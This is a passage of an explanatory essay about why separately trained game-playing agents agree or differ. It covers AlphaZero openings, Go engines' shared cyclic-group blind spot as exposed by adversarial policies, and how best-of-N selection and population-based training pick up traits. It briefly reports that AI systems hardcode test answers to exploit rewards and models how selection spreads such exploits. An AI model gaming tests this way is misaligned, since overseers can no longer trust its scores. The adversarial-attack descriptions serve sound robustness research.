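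The search treats equal and unequal moves very differently. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, a later Go engine of the same type. At each step, the search tries the move with the highest

$$V_a + 1.1\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

where Vₐ is the average value found so far after move a, Pₐ is the network's probability for it, Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Wu notes that when the values are all the same, the search tries each move roughly in proportion to Pₐ. It therefore returns about the same preferences that the network already had. If chance has given one of two equal moves a lead, the search doesn't correct it, so the preference can drift much as it did in the previous section's model.

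A small difference in value has a much larger effect. Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each, and one is better by 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1, or one percentage point of expected score. With 800 tries, the rule above gives the better move about 62% of them. If the network copied that share exactly and the values stayed the same, the share would rise to 72% and then 80% over the next two rounds. An error of 0.02 in the network's value estimate would have the same effect, so two moves count as nearly equal here when their values differ by no more than such errors.

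### What stayed the same between chess runs

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess several times, using a different seed each time and running each for one million steps.

Researchers tried to predict the network's value for a position from simple features, to see what it had learned. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights for the individual pieces were close to the values in chess textbooks. Before seeing these results, Kramnik reached a similar view from 100 games between the versions at 16,000 and 32,000 steps. He judged that the earlier version evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges.

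The network learned standard openings next. Its opening preferences stayed close to uniform for the first 25,000 steps, then quickly shifted between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps to moves that human players would recognize. It took up 1.e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, over a span of about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The total probability it assigned to four common replies to 1.e4 rose from 20%, their share if all 20 legal moves are equally likely, to 80%.

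This order makes sense because a good opening gives a small advantage, which is worth little to a player that soon gives away a piece. Similar reasoning explains why hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps after they learned to build forts. McGrath and colleagues point out that the exact timing would shift if self-play switched to newer versions of the network more or less often than every 1,000 steps.

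The researchers also tested whether the network's internal activity could predict chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to the activity of each layer at each stage of training. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. When they repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed very similarly.

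Two runs are a small sample, and the probes measure only what information a network contains. Two networks could both represent a threat to the queen but weigh it differently when choosing a move. Agreement on these concepts is also less surprising than agreement on style would be, because any strong player has to notice such threats.

### The split over the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, in which White's bishop attacks Black's knight. Black's main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight to attack White's central pawn. The table shows the probability that the network assigned to each of three replies at the end of training, before any search.

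| Run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Each of the four runs strongly preferred one of the two main replies, 3...Nf6 or 3...a6, and gave 3...Bc5 only about 1%. McGrath and colleagues don't find the split surprising, because according to chess theory there is no major difference between the two main replies.

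Four runs are enough to show that both outcomes can happen, but too few to estimate reliably how often each one does. Even if 90% of runs settled on the same reply, a set of four would split evenly about 5% of the time.

The runs looked more alike on White's first move. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the network spread its probability across moves. A uniform choice among the 20 legal first moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits. After training, three runs had 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, about the same as a uniform choice among seven or eight moves. But entropy doesn't depend on which moves are likely, so two runs with different favourite moves could have the same entropy. Some of the spread in probability comes from the noise and random sampling in the training games.

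It is less clear why each run kept playing several first moves but almost gave up one of the two replies to the Ruy Lopez. This may be because every game includes a first move, while only some reach the Ruy Lopez. More examples make the average preference in the training data less noisy, which should slow the drift.

### When should runs agree?

These results fit the hypothesis that separate runs agree where one choice is clearly better and can diverge where the choices are nearly equal. The hypothesis also matches how the search works, since a consistent difference in value pushes every run toward the same choice, and that push is absent when the values are equal.

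The weak point of this hypothesis is how to decide which moves are nearly equal. If we call two moves equal because the runs disagreed about them, the hypothesis can't fail. Chess theory gives an independent standard, but it can change. Players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse for Black, and its reputation improved after Kramnik championed it at the top level. A researcher who had consulted theory decades earlier might have expected every run to choose 3...a6 instead.

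A fair test would measure the gap in quality between the moves before comparing the runs, perhaps by having a strong engine from outside the experiment play many games from each position. The hypothesis would be wrong if fully trained runs often settled on different moves where the gap was large. It would also be doubtful if dozens of runs all chose the same one of two moves with no measurable gap. A bias in the network's design or the training settings could then be leading every run to the same move, regardless of its quality.

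Forcing a run to play the reply it avoids and seeing whether its results get worse would be a less reliable test. A run that prefers 3...a6 has much more practice in the positions that follow it, so it might do badly after 3...Nf6 even if the two moves are equally good. This practice could also reinforce an early preference, because the network would come to value the familiar reply more highly.

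### Shared corner sequences in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. Many games start in the corners, often with a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can then invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally behind it. The invader gets the corner, and the other player gets a strong wall facing the centre. Human players used to consider an early 3-3 invasion dubious.

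AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the 3-3 invasion was the program's most common corner sequence 47 hours into a three-day run. The program later preferred a new variation.

Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method, learned the same 3-3 invasion. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* covers about 110 versions of the engine up to March 2018, and the 12 most common corner patterns all came from 3-3 invasions. In *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, a forum thread from the same period, sorin was surprised that Leela Zero had found nearly all of AlphaGo's peculiar patterns, and wondered whether they were fundamental truths about Go or artifacts of the training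 method. Comparable counts seem to be lacking for KataGo and for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, so the evidence for shared corner play comes mainly from AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero.

The engines differed more in what they played after the invasion. In one continuation, the invader extends once more along the second line. AlphaGo Master, a version of AlphaGo that learned partly from human data, played this in many games, but a contributor to sorin's thread found no example in AlphaGo Zero's released games. Leela Zero discovered the continuation but later mostly played another.

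AlphaGo Zero and Master also differed when an opponent approached a 4-4 stone from both sides. According to 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, Master usually connected its stones solidly, while Zero tended to attach a stone to one of the opponent's. Master played Zero's move once, so the difference was in how often each engine chose it. Their training also differed in more than the seed.

This looks like the pattern in chess, where the engines agree on the main choice but differ in the details. But an engine's preferred moves also change during training, so two engines can differ because one is further along. Leela Zero first preferred a corner formation with a one-space gap between two stones, then moved towards a two-space version that AlphaGo already played often. Anyone comparing the two engines too early would have taken this for a lasting difference.

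In May 2018, the 3-3 invasion fell to tenth place among Leela Zero's corner patterns in one version and twelfth in the next, according to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*. The project had begun using a network from ELF OpenGo earlier that month, but 361points is unsure whether that caused the change.

### How independent were the Go engines?

| Engine | Method | Data from outside its own self-play |
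|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Original self-play method | None |
| AlphaGo Master | Same algorithm and network design, plus hand-made inputs | Human data |
| Leela Zero | Reproduction of AlphaGo Zero | Games by ELF networks, from 2018 |
| ELF OpenGo | Reproduction of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None in its main run |
| KataGo, 2019 run | AlphaZero's method with many changes | None |

These projects wrote their own programs, but they didn't invent their methods separately. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero faithfully. They used a network the same size as the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and the same 1,600 search simulations per move. Wu notes that ELF and Leela Zero networks work in each other's software and that Leela Zero trained partly on games by stronger ELF networks. Leela Zero's games up to March 2018 are therefore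 better evidence of independent discovery than its later ones.

Of the engines that started without human data, KataGo differs most from the others. Its network also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, its inputs include some Go tactics, and it trained on boards of several sizes. It still uses AlphaZero's basic loop, in which a network learns to predict the moves chosen by its own search. If KataGo and AlphaGo Zero tended to play the same corner sequence, that would be stronger evidence that the sequence is good than agreement between more similar engines, but the two could still share a bias.

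The early 3-3 invasion may be an example of such a bias. In another forum thread, *Leela Zero Stuck*, Yakago suggests that engines might favor secure corner territory because they train with limited search and added randomness, which make it harder to attack an opponent's stones in open areas. Uberdude points out that AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero both favored the invasion while they were still weaker than a good amateur. Uberdude doubts that such weak players had found a truth about Go that people had missed for so long, and suspects a simpler cause, such as how the rules score unfinished positions.

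Neither explanation has much direct evidence, and a move can be good even if an engine first adopts it for a poor reason. Yakago asks whether an engine trained with 100,000 simulations per move would play differently. If it stopped playing the invasion, the shared settings would be the more likely explanation.

A shared method can also give engines the same weaknesses. Beginners soon learn about ladders, long chases that can cross the whole board and end in a capture. AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in training, and ELF OpenGo learned slowly and never fully mastered them. KataGo's inputs directly identify stones that a ladder can capture, so its network has much less to learn. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* mentions a famous Go problem on which modern engines all failed in some of the same ways. The next section covers a weakness against cyclic groups of stones.

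To separate the effect of the seed from these other differences, researchers would need to train the same Go engine several times, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess. In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian, Zitnick and colleagues listed robustness to random initialization among the questions that the original AlphaZero work had left open. The computation required is a major obstacle, since ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for nine days to reach superhuman strength. KataGo surpassed ELF with about one-fiftieth of the computation, which makes repeated runs more practical.

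Today's engines are even less suitable for a test of independent discovery. *Experimental Neural Nets* describes some later KataGo networks that trained partly on positions from human games and other outside sources, in part to correct how they evaluated a difficult corner sequence. In April 2026, KataGo's public training run also began using a network from outside contributors, who shared their training data. New chess projects also borrow from earlier engines. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for example, builds on AlphaZero's framework and names KataGo as its closest practical precedent. If these engines play alike, their common origin may be part of the reason.

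## Why do separately trained Go engines share a blind spot?

Superhuman Go engines can lose to opponents that a beginner would beat. This happens when the engine builds a cyclic group, a set of connected stones that forms a loop. KataGo often rates such a group as safe when its opponent is close to capturing it, and several other engines make the same mistake. The most likely causes are features the engines share, such as learning from games against themselves. Retraining an engine with another seed would probably repeat the error, so comparing the two runs would not reveal it.

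### What is a cyclic group?

In Go, stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so players constantly have to judge which groups have few liberties left.

A cyclic group forms a ring, usually around a few enemy stones. Those stones look lost because the ring cuts them off from help. But if the enemy also surrounds the ring from the outside, the ring can run out of liberties. A person can easily prevent this by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

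In the forum thread *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer David Wu compares the engine's network to a game of telephone. Each convolutional layer combines information from each point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves at most one point per layer. Wu suggests that the network learned to count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

In an invented example, a row of 20 stones has three liberties. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total coming from one side and passes the sum on, and the same happens in the other direction. Once the totals have travelled the whole row, any stone can add the totals from both sides to its own liberties and get three. If the ends are joined to make a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they keep growing. After 40 steps they have gone round twice in each direction, and a stone with no liberties of its own gets 12.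 A group with 12 liberties is in no immediate danger, but one with three may be.

Wu is more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens. The main evidence is that the error disappears when someone breaks the ring. When researchers changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the liberties and the best next moves stayed the same and the score moved by at most one point. However, KataGo receives liberty counts as an input, so a simple miscount can't be the whole explanation. The network may be misjudging something less direct, such as how many liberties the group could gain.

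### An adversary that beginners can beat

That test comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

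The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule. They then trained another adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it discovered cyclic groups.

In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring over more than 100 moves. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before the capture.

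The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where visits measure how much an engine searches before it moves. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a better move in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

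The adversary that beats KataGo is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It wins by exploiting a specific error in KataGo, so those wins don't measure its general strength.

### Do other engines have the same flaw?

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low compared with 97%, but a beginner should practically never win such a game.

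People have done better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without a computer's help. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the public server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt (Tencent's engine), Leela Zero and Sai.

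A cyclic attack has two parts, which explains how the automated adversary could have low win rates while human players won. The attacker must first get the engine to build a ring, and the engine must then misjudge the danger. The adversary had learned to steer KataGo, and its search kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it was playing Leela Zero. A person who understands the attack can adapt to how another engine plays.

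An early version of KataGo shows how an engine can have the flaw and still avoid losing. Partway through its training, the adversary began to lose more often to this version, even as it improved against later ones. From the games, the researchers think the early version was no better at judging the positions but played more defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

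The human wins are limited evidence because people tend to publish their successes, so we don't know how many attempts failed or whether some engines are harder to beat than others. Wu tested the second part of the attack directly by giving cyclic positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another reproduction of AlphaZero. All three badly misevaluated the positions.

The flaw also arose independently fewer times than the list of affected engines suggests. Leela Zero trained partly on ELF games, as the previous section described, and Leela Zero's creator co-wrote the paper on Sai. Finding the flaw in a newly trained engine with no shared data would be better evidence that it arises independently.

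### Is the network design to blame?

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that all the affected engines used convolutional networks. If Wu's explanation depends on information moving between neighbouring points, a network that can connect distant points directly might not have the blind spot.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. They trained it from scratch, using only games it played against itself. At its strongest setting, it won two of three games against professionals.

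The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against this engine, about the same as against ELF OpenGo. But after more training against this engine, it won 78%, even when the engine used 65,536 visits. So if an adversary trained against one engine rarely beats another, that is poor evidence that the second engine is safe. Wu expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would also win consistently, though nobody seems to have tried it.

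The transformer's error also depended on the ring. In one position on a small 11-by-11 board, Black was ahead, but the engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the engine's estimate for White fell to 1.7%.

Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network in a similar way to compare it with their transformer. Both engines became vulnerable early in training and stayed vulnerable as they grew stronger. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional engine, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers.

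These results are strong evidence that convolution is not the only cause, but the network's design may still affect how severe the problem is. At the same playing strength, the transformer may have been slightly harder to exploit than the convolutional network. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly lowered the success rate of cyclic attacks from an average of about 70%. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the flaw.

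### Why self-play might miss the error

With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither side has a reason to attack or defend it. Self-play games then rarely produce the result that would correct the evaluation. A different opponent might attack the ring and expose the mistake.

Such positions are also uncommon. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large cyclic group that is not already safe for some other reason. A method of judging groups that fails only on these is almost always right, so training does little to make the network replace it with a more complicated one.

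Engines have kept making the error after training on many examples, so rarity doesn't fully explain it. In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the second study, Wu adds that cyclic groups come in a vast number of varieties. The ring can be large or small, the stones inside can be alive or dead, and several groups may be racing to capture each other. Networks learn ordinary fights well enough to handle new ones, but little of this skill seems to carry over to fights around a ring.

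The argument that self-play causes the shared blind spot still rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. All the engines tested learned from self-play games, so the experiments could not compare them with engines trained without it. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using algorithms designed to find strategies that no opponent can exploit, but did not test either on Go.

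### Attempts to repair the flaw

Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. About 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions at first, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new networks when they used a moderate amount of search. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the new networks, it found new versions of the attack.

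Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive repair, alternating for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. After each round, KataGo usually beat every adversary it had played so far, provided it searched at least a little. They then trained one last adversary against the final version. The table shows how often adversaries won after training against each engine.

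| Engine | Training against cyclic attacks | Adversary wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
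| Vision transformer | None | Not given | 78% at 65,536 |

The adversaries behind the 47% and 75% figures had different amounts of training and found different attacks, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The repairs increased the computation needed to find an attack, but the adversary that beat the May 2024 version still needed only about 9% as much as KataGo itself.

Human players see the new attacks as variations on one trick, and knowing how to stop one is almost enough to stop the rest, but the networks seem to learn each variation separately. Wu thinks each adversary finds one or two of the many flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then gains little from finding others.

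One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from taking one back. The adversary won 91% of games against that version at 512 visits, but none against the 2022 version or the vision transformer, even when they searched only four positions per move. This flaw may be specific to some networks, but nobody retrained the adversary against the other engines, and the cyclic adversary also did badly against new engines before retraining.

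### Has KataGo fixed it since?

In 2026, KataGo released new networks that use transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says they are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. This is weak evidence that they handle cyclic groups better, since earlier engines became stronger without losing the flaw. The new networks may also benefit from the cyclic positions that David Wu added to the training data. Results against a newly trained adversary would show whether they still have the flaw, but none seem to have appeared. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go engines still struggle with.

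### What comparing runs cannot reveal

Suppose that a fraction q of runs with the same recipe make a particular error. The chance that two runs differ on it is

$$2q(1-q)$$

The chance that two runs disagree is 50% when half the runs make the error, but only about 2% when 99% of them do. When every run makes it, the chance is zero, just as it is when none do. So we can't tell from agreement between runs whether they are all right or all wrong, and adding more seeds doesn't help. If they all make the error, a majority vote will be wrong too.

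Researchers have not trained a Go engine many times with the same recipe and checked each run for the cyclic flaw, so its exact frequency across seeds is unknown. But the flaw appeared in engines with different code, different networks and separately generated games. Runs that differ only in their seed have even more in common, so they would probably share it too.

Ratings may not reveal the error either, because they usually come from games between engines that share it. The test suggested in the previous section has the same problem. It uses a strong outside engine to measure whether two moves are equally good, and that engine could also misjudge a move that leads to a cyclic group.

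Finding a shared error requires a test that doesn't depend on the runs disagreeing, such as a position with a known answer or an opponent trained to exploit mistakes. The seed can matter here too, because adversaries differ in what they find. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the KataGo version that had been through nine rounds, starting from different stages of the original adversary's training. Both won at least 81% of games at 512 visits but no more than 5% at 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round won 59% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, so testing with only the other two would have made that version seem fairly safe with more search.

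## What does keeping the best run select for?

Keeping the best of several runs selects for whatever raises the score, whether or not the designer wanted it. The cyclic blind spot in Go probably appears in nearly every run, so choosing another run would not remove it. But when only some runs have a trait, choosing among them changes how likely the final agent is to have it.

Training improves one policy through many small updates. Choosing the best of several finished runs is a second round of optimisation, which selects among whole strategies. In the corridor from the first section, an agent that has settled at the worse end will probably stay there, but a researcher who trains ten agents and keeps the best can easily end up with one that found the better end.

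### The best of ten runs

An exploit is a way of earning reward that the designer did not intend. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely use exploits to score well, for example by hardcoding the answers to test cases.

Suppose that a fraction p of runs find an exploit that always outscores honest play. The best of N runs is honest only if none of them found it, so the chance that the best run carries the exploit is

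$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 10% of runs find the exploit, there is a 65% chance that the best of 10 runs uses it and an 88% chance that the best of 20 does. Halving the share of runs that find it to 5% lowers the chance for the best of 20 only to 64%. The same calculation applies to good discoveries, which is why researchers train several agents.

A smaller advantage in score weakens the effect. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and the exploit raises a run's average score by one standard deviation. If 10% of runs have the exploit, the best of 10 has it about 29% of the time and the best of 20 about 36%. If a trait equally common among runs doesn't affect the score, the chance stays at 10% however many runs the researcher compares. In the maze experiments, for example, picking the highest-scoring run would not make a preference for the line over the gem more likely, but the researcher would still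 end up with whichever preference that run happened to have.

### Lucky seeds and lucky checkpoints

Reporting only the best few runs, which Henderson and colleagues criticised, can greatly inflate a result. In the simplified Cartpole example, the average run scores 89, but the best of five scores 211 on average. The higher number fairly describes what someone gets by training five agents and keeping the best, but it is misleading as a description of a typical run or in a comparison with a method that was run only once.

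Researchers can also select for luck when they choose training settings, called hyperparameters. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, used automatic search programs to tune PPO on Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. They then tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. Lower numbers are better:

| Search method | Seeds used for tuning | Result on tuning seeds | Result on new seeds |
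|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB, an evolutionary search | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB looked better than random search on the tuning seeds and did much worse on new seeds. A more powerful search can find settings that suit particular seeds. Some of the best single runs in the study came from unstable settings with low median scores.

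Tuning on more seeds did not reliably solve the problem. Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three seeds generally made test results worse, apparently because it made the search harder. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, also found that repeating each setting did not help on two small control tasks. Repeats take up computing time that could go to trying other settings.

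Testing the chosen settings on separate seeds shows how good they are, though it does not improve them. Eimer and colleagues recommend this, along with an equal tuning budget for every method in a comparison. They noted in 2023 that papers rarely reported their tuning seeds, so readers could not tell whether a new method's results came from the seeds it was tuned on while the older method's came from separate seeds.

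Selection can happen within a single run too. Programs save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and researchers often keep the one with the best score. If 100 checkpoints are equally good but each test score contains random noise, the highest score will overstate the chosen checkpoint's performance by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, on average. Retesting that checkpoint on new episodes removes this bias.

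In an image classification experiment in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained 50 networks at a time with a hand-tuned schedule and selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy that any of them reached. The selected checkpoints averaged 80.5% on the images used to choose them and 76.0% on separate test images. Selection may explain only part of this drop, because the images used to choose checkpoints came from the original training collection and the test images did not.

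### Population-based training

Population-based training selects among runs while they are still going. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method and tested it on populations of 10 to 80 reinforcement learning agents. One version works as follows:

1. Start a population of agents with different random weights and different settings.
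2. Train each agent for one to ten million steps.
3. Rank the agents by their average reward over their last ten episodes.
4. Have each agent in the bottom 20% replace its weights and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, then return to step 2.

Each agent can compare its score with the latest scores whenever it has trained for long enough, so the agents don't have to wait for each other. At the end, the researchers keep the agent with the highest score.

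Jaderberg and colleagues compared this with training the same number of agents separately, with random settings and no copying. On 15 tasks in a 3D world, the best agent's average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, it rose from 147% to 181%. They attribute the improvement to settings that can change during training and to copying, which spreads one agent's lucky discovery to others. When rewards are rare, this means only one agent in the population has to find the reward.

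Some of the benefit of a large population comes from having more tries. Even without copying, the best of 80 agents outscored the best of 10 by 8% to 18% on the four Atari games, though the agents differed in their settings as well as their seeds. With ten agents, population-based training did worse than separate training on two of the four games. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that the method is greedy and can get stuck when the population is too small to stay varied.

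### How fast one lineage takes over

Copying an agent's weights copies its whole strategy, including habits that don't affect the score. Suppose one agent in a population of 40 finds a better strategy, and it and its descendants always rank at the top. In each round, the bottom eight agents each copy a randomly chosen agent from the top eight. A lineage with one member therefore gains one on average, and it keeps doubling on average each round until it fills the top eight. After that, all eight copies come from it.

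The lineage therefore grows from 1 agent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, taking over the population in about seven rounds. At one to ten million steps per round, that is 7 to 70 million steps. Jaderberg and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 250 million steps.

Takeovers are slower in practice because no lineage always scores highest. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew for a population of Atari agents, several branches survived for a long time, but every final agent descended from the same initial agent. Some narrowing is inevitable even when no lineage is better than another, because a lineage that dies out cannot return.

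Forty agents at the end of population-based training are a poor substitute for forty independent runs. They may all share a strategy because it is the best one, or because one early ancestor happened to have it. To see how much chance affects the outcome, researchers have to repeat the training of the whole population. Jaderberg and colleagues did this three times for each Atari experiment.

### Immediate gains and slower strategies

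Population-based training compares agents on how well they are doing now, so it can discard one that would have done better later. Dalibard and Jaderberg studied a clear case of this with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Good schedules usually keep the learning rate high for much of training and then lower it. But lowering it at any point improves performance immediately, so agents that lower it early win the comparisons, and the whole population ends up with small updates too soon. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, schedules found by population-based training led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

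Their fix, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group competes on current performance, as before. In another, extra workers copy the networks and train the copies with the first group's settings, and the networks compete on how quickly their copies improve. If a copy is clearly improving faster than the first group's best network, its weights replace that network's. More groups can form a longer chain. The method reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. It also learned faster and scored higher than ordinary population-based training when teaching two simulated robots to walk, with each experiment run three times.

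FIRE PBT assumes that when two networks perform about equally well under similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. In some comparisons it also assumes that learning curves rise quickly at first and then level off. These assumptions suit the learning-rate problem but not the search for a sparse reward, where an agent's learning curve stays flat until its first success. Such an agent shows no improvement to select on, even if it is about to make a discovery, so FIRE PBT probably does little for strategies that pay off suddenly.

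### Selecting on wins in Capture the Flag

A population of agents can be trained on one measure and selected on another. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this with Capture the Flag, a team game in which players try to carry the opponents' flag back to their own base. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because a single result gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped. The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of game event, such as capturing a flag.

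Reinforcement learning trained each agent on its internal rewards, while population-based training selected agents on their estimated chance of winning. An agent that was likely to lose to another copied the other agent's policy, settings and internal rewards, then occasionally changed some of the values by 20%. This protects against one kind of exploit, in which an agent collects points without helping its team win. Such an agent could do very well by its own internal rewards, but it would lose matches and be more likely to copy a better agent.

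The researchers kept the games varied by drawing teammates and opponents from the whole population, favouring agents of similar skill, and by generating a new map for each game. After each change of settings, an agent had 1,000 games to learn before it could change again. These measures did not stop lineages from disappearing, because losing agents still copied the policies of better ones.

The agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen. Two professional game testers who practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours won only 25% of their games. But selecting agents for wins can leave the whole population with the same weakness, as self-play seems to have done in Go.

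### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar's designers dealt with this problem by training some agents specifically to find weaknesses. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players choose one of three races, build an army and fight. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained twelve agents together in a league:

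- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat every kind of opponent. These were the agents that later played against people.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

All twelve earned their reward by winning, but they faced different opponents. During training, the league also saved almost 900 frozen copies of the agents as opponents. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the usual rule makes it play that opponent in proportion to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent always beats nine opponents and always loses to a tenth. If it played them all equally often, it would win 90% of its games and could look nearly finished. Under this rule, it would play only the tenth.

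In population-based training, a strategy disappears when every agent that uses it copies another agent. In the league, a frozen copy stays available as an opponent, as in the sumo experiments. The researchers also kept the exploiters different from the main agents by resetting them to an agent trained on human games. League exploiters had a 25% chance of a reset each time they added a copy to the league, while main exploiters were reset every time. An exploiter could specialise in a strategy that was easy to counter, because its purpose was to give the main agents something to learn from.

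Human games were another source of variety. Every agent started by imitating them and was penalized for straying too far from human play. The main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy drawn at random from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues found that this was critical for good results, since an agent exploring on its own is very unlikely to discover a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps.

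The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. They played anonymously online, so opponents could not study AlphaStar and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results do not measure how well it would withstand such preparation. AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed some of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained towards specified goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters were.

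### Discarding runs that fail a safety test

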